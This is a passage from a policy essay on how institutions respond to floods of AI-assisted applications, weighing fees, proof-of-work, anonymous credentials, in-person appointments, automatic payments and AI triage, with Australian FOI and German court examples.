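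Live tests give newcomers a better chance because they measure the work itself, but running them takes time. The jobs in Cui and colleagues' data attracted 51 bids on average. A 15-minute test call with every bidder would take almost 13 hours, which is too long for a $200 job. The client might test only five bidders, in 75 minutes, but if reviews determine which five, newcomers will never be tested. Picking one or two of the five at random from bidders without reviews would be a small burden on the client and would give some newcomers a start.

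### Did the old signal reward merit?

Making something hard to write doesn't make it better. John McGinnis, another law professor whom Sag discusses, argues that scholars should judge AI-assisted work by whether it improves understanding, not by how much unaided labour went into it. The same objection applies to judging applicants by the effort they put into cover letters. A parent with two jobs has less time to tailor a letter than a student on holiday, and a good programmer may write poor English.

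Some evidence supports this view. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment in which software that corrected jobseekers' writing got more of them hired, and their employers were no less satisfied. If clumsy English had been a reliable sign of bad work, satisfaction should have fallen. But the software only corrected what applicants had written, so they still had to show that they had read the advertisement.

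On Freelancer.com, the letters predicted who would finish the job, so they can't have reflected only fluency and free time, though they probably reflected those too. AI helps a freelancer who understands the job but writes badly if clients have another way to see what she can do. If clients respond by looking only at past reviews, her improved letter will count for much less.

The new signals can also be unfair. Someone who is good with AI tools may look like a better worker than someone who isn't. If employers also use AI to read the letters, the applicant's choice of tool may matter too. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that AI systems judging cover letters favored those written by certain models, regardless of the candidate's quality. An applicant could then lose a job because of which chatbot she used.

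## What can take the place of effort, and who pays for it?

An institution that can no longer rely on effort can ask applicants for something else that agents don't have in unlimited supply, such as money, a verified identity or an hour in a waiting room. Or it can keep applications easy to submit and reduce the work of handling each one.

### Fees, deposits and penalties

A fee costs an agent as much as it costs a person, so better AI doesn't weaken it. In September 2025 the Australian government introduced a bill that would have allowed fees for freedom of information (FOI) requests, which anyone can make to ask for government documents. Agencies had received 43,456 requests in the previous financial year, 25% more than the year before. Witnesses to a Senate inquiry expected a fee of about A$50, according to the *Key issues* chapter of the inquiry's report.

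People could still have requested their own personal information for free, and such requests made up 74% of the total. Charging A$50 for each of the other 26% would have raised at most A$565,000 a year, less than A$1 for every hour staff spent on FOI in 2023–24. The fee would therefore have helped the agencies mainly by discouraging requests.

The fee wouldn't have deterred everyone equally. The Australian Lawyers Alliance argued that hostile governments and big companies would easily pay it, whereas a small news outlet might make a hundred requests a year, which would cost A$5,000. The bill required a waiver for financial hardship, but critics objected that waivers can be difficult to negotiate and that applying for one is another burden.

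A fee per request also doesn't limit how long each request takes to process. Some had taken more than 200 hours, so the bill would separately have let agencies refuse any request that needed more than 40. An AI agent could try to split a 200-hour request into five, but each part would need its own fee. Emily Mitchell, an investigative researcher, told the inquiry that many of her investigations would have exceeded the 40-hour cap, including one into the monitoring of an oil disaster.

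There was little evidence that AI had caused the surge. Officials said some agencies were receiving long, confusing requests written with AI's help, but no law requires agencies to record them. Requests to the online safety regulator had risen by 2,288% in one year, but many came from a campaign to tie up its staff, and most came through a single website. Few of the campaigners would have paid A$50 each to make a request.

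The governing Labor Party was the only party to support the changes, according to The Daily Aus' *The Govt has ditched plans to restrict FOI requests*. The Senate dropped the bill on 5 March 2026, according to the Parliament of Australia's page on the *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025*. Schmitz and colleagues include reintroducing these fees among responses that appear effective, but the fees never took effect.

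Fees are a poor replacement for forms that sorted applicants by need. In the earlier example, £100 was worth 300 points of wellbeing to Asha, the needier applicant, and 40 to Ben. A £10 fee would lower Asha's wellbeing by 30 points and Ben's by 4, so both would still apply. To deter Ben, the fee would have to exceed £100, and it would then deter Asha too. A fee does deter people who will probably fail, since someone with a 5% chance of £100 has no reason to pay £10 to try. But Asha may not know her chances, or have £10. Many jurisdictions ban fees for welfare applications.

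A refundable deposit costs honest applicants less, provided they can spare the money until the office returns it. An ordinary lawsuit in Hesse's social courts takes 20 months, so a plaintiff there would have to go without a €50 deposit for that long.

A penalty for failed claims requires no upfront payment, but it can deter people who are right. Suppose a claimant has a 30% chance of winning, roughly as in objections to German job centres. If winning returns €100 and losing brings a €50 penalty, objecting loses €5 on average. Limiting the penalty to dishonest claims would avoid this, but staff would then have to investigate each failed claim closely enough to tell a lie from a mistake. Legal costs can have a similar effect. In October, The Point's *'Financial coercion'* (2026) reported that Australian crossbench politicians were pushing to stop the government from using such costs to deter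 freedom of information requests.

### Making the computer work

Proof-of-work makes the sender's computer solve a puzzle before a message goes through. Dwork and Naor proposed the idea in 1992 in *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail*. In hashcash, the best-known version, the computer tries one number after another, hashing each together with the message details, until the resulting code starts with enough zeros. Nobody can predict the code without computing it, but the recipient can check the answer with a single calculation. The details include the recipient's address and the time, so a spammer can't reuse an old answer.

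The puzzle has to make spam unprofitable without stopping honest senders. Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard it would need to be. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, and the spammer might want to earn another $1 from it. Advertisers could pay 0.1 cents an email, so the spammer had to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in $2. To prevent that, each email would have to take 43 seconds of computing.

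An honest computer sent about 60 emails a day on average, which left room for 33 times as many before accounting for differences in computer speed. Spammers would buy fast machines, and even the puzzles least sensitive to speed took four times as long on a slow computer as on a fast one, which reduced the margin to about eight times.

Spammers also hijacked other people's computers. If they controlled a million of them, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, or one every 346 seconds. This limit is only about four times what the average honest sender sends, and many honest senders exceed it. Laurie and Clayton checked one day's records from a large British internet provider and found that hourly limits based on these calculations would have held up 5% or 13% of legitimate users, depending on the method.

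Agents make the comparison worse because they already run on cheap computing. If a processor costs 5 cents an hour to rent, a puzzle would have to keep it busy for 20 hours to add $1 to the cost of a false refund claim. An honest customer's phone would have to do the same work.

Proof-of-work has nevertheless returned as a defence against AI crawlers, programs that copy websites to supply AI models with text. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that they obey it selectively. Anubis, a free tool, makes a visitor's browser solve a hash puzzle before the page loads. In tests reported in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Anubis blocked simple scrapers that fetch pages without a browser.

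Those scrapers couldn't run the puzzle's code, and they also identified themselves by their default names, so their failure doesn't show that the cost of computing deters anyone. At 5 cents an hour for computing time, a one-second puzzle adds about $14 to the cost of copying a million pages. Puzzles can still protect a server from a sudden burst of requests, because the server can hold back resources until it has checked an answer, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) explains. Honest visitors have a short wait, which is longest for people with old phones.

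### Proving who you are, or only that you are someone

A government digital identity lets an office limit each person to one claim, whatever software the person uses. The office can also fill in details the state already holds, which saves honest applicants work. More than 100 jurisdictions have such a system, but Schmitz and colleagues note that quality varies drastically, and they do not settle how much these systems reduce flooding.

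Identity checks also end anonymity. The Australian bill would have required FOI applicants to give their full names. Agencies wanted this because, to have an abusive applicant declared vexatious, they had to prove that several anonymous requests came from the same person. But a whistleblower who wants to see her own department's files has good reason not to give her name.

Many websites don't need to know a user's name. Proof of personhood aims to show only that an account belongs to one distinct human. In June 2026 Cloudflare, whose network protects many websites, announced a related system called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes the design, which still needs a full security analysis. Suppose a woman who subscribes to a VPN, which hides her network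 address, wants to buy a train ticket.

1. The VPN company gives her browser a few tokens, called endorsements, because she is a paying customer.
2. The ticket site exchanges one endorsement for a credential. The site learns that a company it trusts issued the endorsement, but not which company.
3. Her browser presents the credential when she visits. The site learns only that its hidden balance is high enough. It can raise or lower the balance, or refuse to renew the credential, but it can't link her visits to each other.

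The credential proves that a company the site trusts once vouched for somebody, and that the holder is still within the site's limit. It doesn't prove that the same person, or any person, is at the keyboard, because any program with the secret data stored in the browser can produce the proof. Scanning the owner's face at each visit wouldn't solve this, because she could pass the scan and then let an agent take over. A site that recorded names might notice one customer's credential in constant use, but PACT is designed to hide whose credential it is.

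Mozilla wants people to be able to lend credentials to their own agents while remaining accountable for what the agents do. A blind customer's agent could then buy her ticket on a site that now rejects it as a bot. The limit on each credential protects against abuse. Mozilla suggests anonymous credit tokens as a building block for PACT. These tokens prevent several programs from using one credential at the same time, according to the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026), a draft internet standard. Cloudflare and Google are exploring them as a way to limit AI agents, according to Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens*.

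A fraudster who borrows a credential therefore gets only its owner's share of attempts. In the refund example, three attempts at a $50 item are worth $1.35 after the agent's expenses. The safeguard works if people demand more than $1.35 to lend a credential, as they might if they could lose easy access to many sites when it is misused.

However, the site can't see which company vouched for a visitor, so it has to give everyone the starting limit that suits the least reliable company. Mozilla counts phone numbers as naturally scarce, but in many countries a phone verification costs pennies. If a site trusts companies that check only a phone number, a fraudster could get a credential for little more than the price of that verification.

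*PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) predicts that people will farm tokens, and that the remedy would be to check visitors' hardware, which would give device makers power over who can browse. It also objects that some legitimate visitors have no company to vouch for them, including archive crawlers, news-feed readers and users of the privacy network Tor. Mozilla answers that these visitors could still solve a CAPTCHA or open an account, so they would be no worse off than now. But sites may stop maintaining those routes once most of their customers have credentials. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) points out that it is also unclear what will count as good evidence of personhood, particularly when the visitor may be software acting for a person.

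### Turning up in person

An agent can't attend an appointment in person, so attendance shows that there is a person behind an application. It is much weaker evidence about the application itself, since an agent may have written everything the applicant brings. A video interview is weaker still, because applicants can read out answers as an agent supplies them.

Appointments use up the staff time they are meant to protect. At 20 minutes each, one official can see 24 people in an eight-hour day, so an office with 100 applications a day would need five officials for interviews alone. Applicants pay fares and lose wages, and the trip is hardest for people who are ill or care for small children. Making the trip longer doesn't help identify the needy either, as the Indonesian experiment showed.

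An office could instead interview a random tenth of applicants. A fraudster who files 100 claims under invented names would then get invitations to about ten interviews that nobody can attend, while each honest applicant would have a 90% chance of not being interviewed. An official could visit those who can't travel.

### Making applications easier to process

Forms with fixed fields keep submissions short, and software can check the simplest ones without a person. But agents can fill them in too, and a claimant whose problem doesn't fit the fields still needs somewhere to explain it.

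Paying benefits automatically removes the application, so agents can't flood the system with claims. If official records already show that a family has a new baby and a low income, the state can send the money without waiting for a claim. This helps people who have never heard of the benefit, and the result doesn't depend on who has the better agent. However, agencies have to share data, which often requires new laws and can take years. Taxpayers also face the full bill at once, including payments to people who would never have claimed. People missing from the records, perhaps because they are homeless or work for cash, would still need a way to apply, and might not know they had missed a payment.

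Offices can also use AI to sort applications, draft replies or decide routine cases. So far most have used it for a single step, such as detecting forged medical certificates in Brazil. Many countries restrict automated government decisions by law. In Australia, a bill that the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced in September 2026 would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Even when AI only ranks cases for an official to decide, a low ranking in effect becomes an automated refusal if staff never reach the bottom of the list.

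If a claimant and the office both use AI, her chatbot might turn three sentences about her rent into 60 pages, which the office's AI then summarizes in a paragraph. If each step preserves the decisive fact 95% of the time, that fact will be missing from the summary for about one claimant in ten, and she may never find out why the office refused her. Applicants' agents will also learn to tailor claims to the office's AI, so people with weaker agents would do worse for reasons unrelated to their claims, much like jobseekers who used the wrong chatbot to write their letters. An office can reduce both risks by asking claimants for a few sentences and having staff read a random sample of the original submissions.

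### What governments have chosen so far

The table condenses Schmitz and colleagues' list of possible responses. The last column shows in how many of their 84 cases governments have used each response.

| Response | Examples | Main advantage | Main drawback | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add friction | Fees, appointments, rate limits, closing online channels | Quick, and has worked before | Unequal access | 14 (17%) |
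| Reduce what applicants can gain | Smaller payments, stricter eligibility, fines for failed applications | Better agents don't weaken it | Needs political agreement and may not reduce the workload | No figure |
| Redesign the service | Structured forms with identity checks, automatic payment | Can improve the service for everyone | Expensive, and can take years | 13 (15%) |
| Use AI in processing | Triage, correspondence, routine decisions | Can handle far more cases | Legal limits and dependence on suppliers | 21 (25%) |

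Most of these responses were small. One redesign was a South Korean service for checking whether case numbers are genuine, and none was as ambitious as automatic payment. Schmitz and colleagues recorded no explicit response in 44% of the cases.

Friction is usually the fastest response because it needs little preparation. An office that already takes payments can raise its fee, and Japanese officials blocked network addresses during a consultation. By the time an office notices a surge, it is too late to start a redesign that takes three years. But friction needs political support where the law has to change, and Australia's fees failed after six months in parliament.

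Friction is hardest on poorer people because they have less of whatever it takes to get through it. A$50 is a larger share of a small income, an hourly worker loses pay by attending an appointment, and an identity app requires a suitable phone. Rich people could already pay someone to write for them before chatbots existed, so friction mainly removes access that poorer people have only just gained.

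Some friction can target companies instead of citizens. A Dutch reform stopped intermediary companies from collecting fees on certain types of request. These companies then have less reason to file in bulk, but a homeowner can still object to her own property valuation.

### How serious is the damage?

Schmitz and colleagues don't expect flooding to pose a severe operational risk. They think governments may "muddle through", a term they take from Lindblom (1959), by making small, late changes that keep offices running but don't serve the public especially well. On this view, the most likely harm is that friction returns and people lose the easier access that AI gave them.

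Two law professors, Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the press. They argue that AI does this damage even when people use it as its makers intend, because people lose the skills needed for the tasks they hand over. They add that automated decisions remove the moments when officials would have stopped to reflect or disagree, and that people deal with each other less, which weakens the shared purpose that institutions need. A favourable reviewer in Jotwell, a law journal, conceded that readers with no enthusiasm for AI may find much to disagree with.

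The evidence on workload so far favours Schmitz and colleagues. Hesse's social courts mostly coped with their extra cases in 2025, and officials in Japan and Germany cleared repetitive comments in batches. But new cases in Hesse rose faster in early 2026, and some British employment tribunal hearings are years away. Schmitz and colleagues didn't measure whether governments' responses worked, and they rely partly on surges from a time when a longer form would still have discouraged people.

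An office can process every case on time and still decide badly, so backlogs can't show whether Hartzog and Silbey's claim is right. Some of the evidence fits their claim. Parents in England send formal letters instead of talking to the school, some German claimants trust a chatbot over the court, and some English councils use AI to judge the tone of planning comments.

Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the view that the harm follows from AI's design. AI helped parents with very low literacy at Parkside School to set out their concerns at last. It has also brought curl's maintainers more genuine vulnerability reports, which they still judge with their own expertise. These cases suggest that the harm depends on what people use AI for and who checks the result. But skills can take years to fade, so it is too early to rule out a slower decline.

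Both predictions could come true in the same office. Suppose a benefits office responds to a surge by having AI recommend decisions, and the wait falls from ten weeks to two. The office has coped with the surge, as Schmitz and colleagues expect. But if staff now approve whatever the AI recommends, they have stopped exercising judgement, as Hartzog and Silbey fear. The office could test for this by hiding the AI's recommendation in a random sample of cases and checking whether staff agree with it less often when they can't see it.
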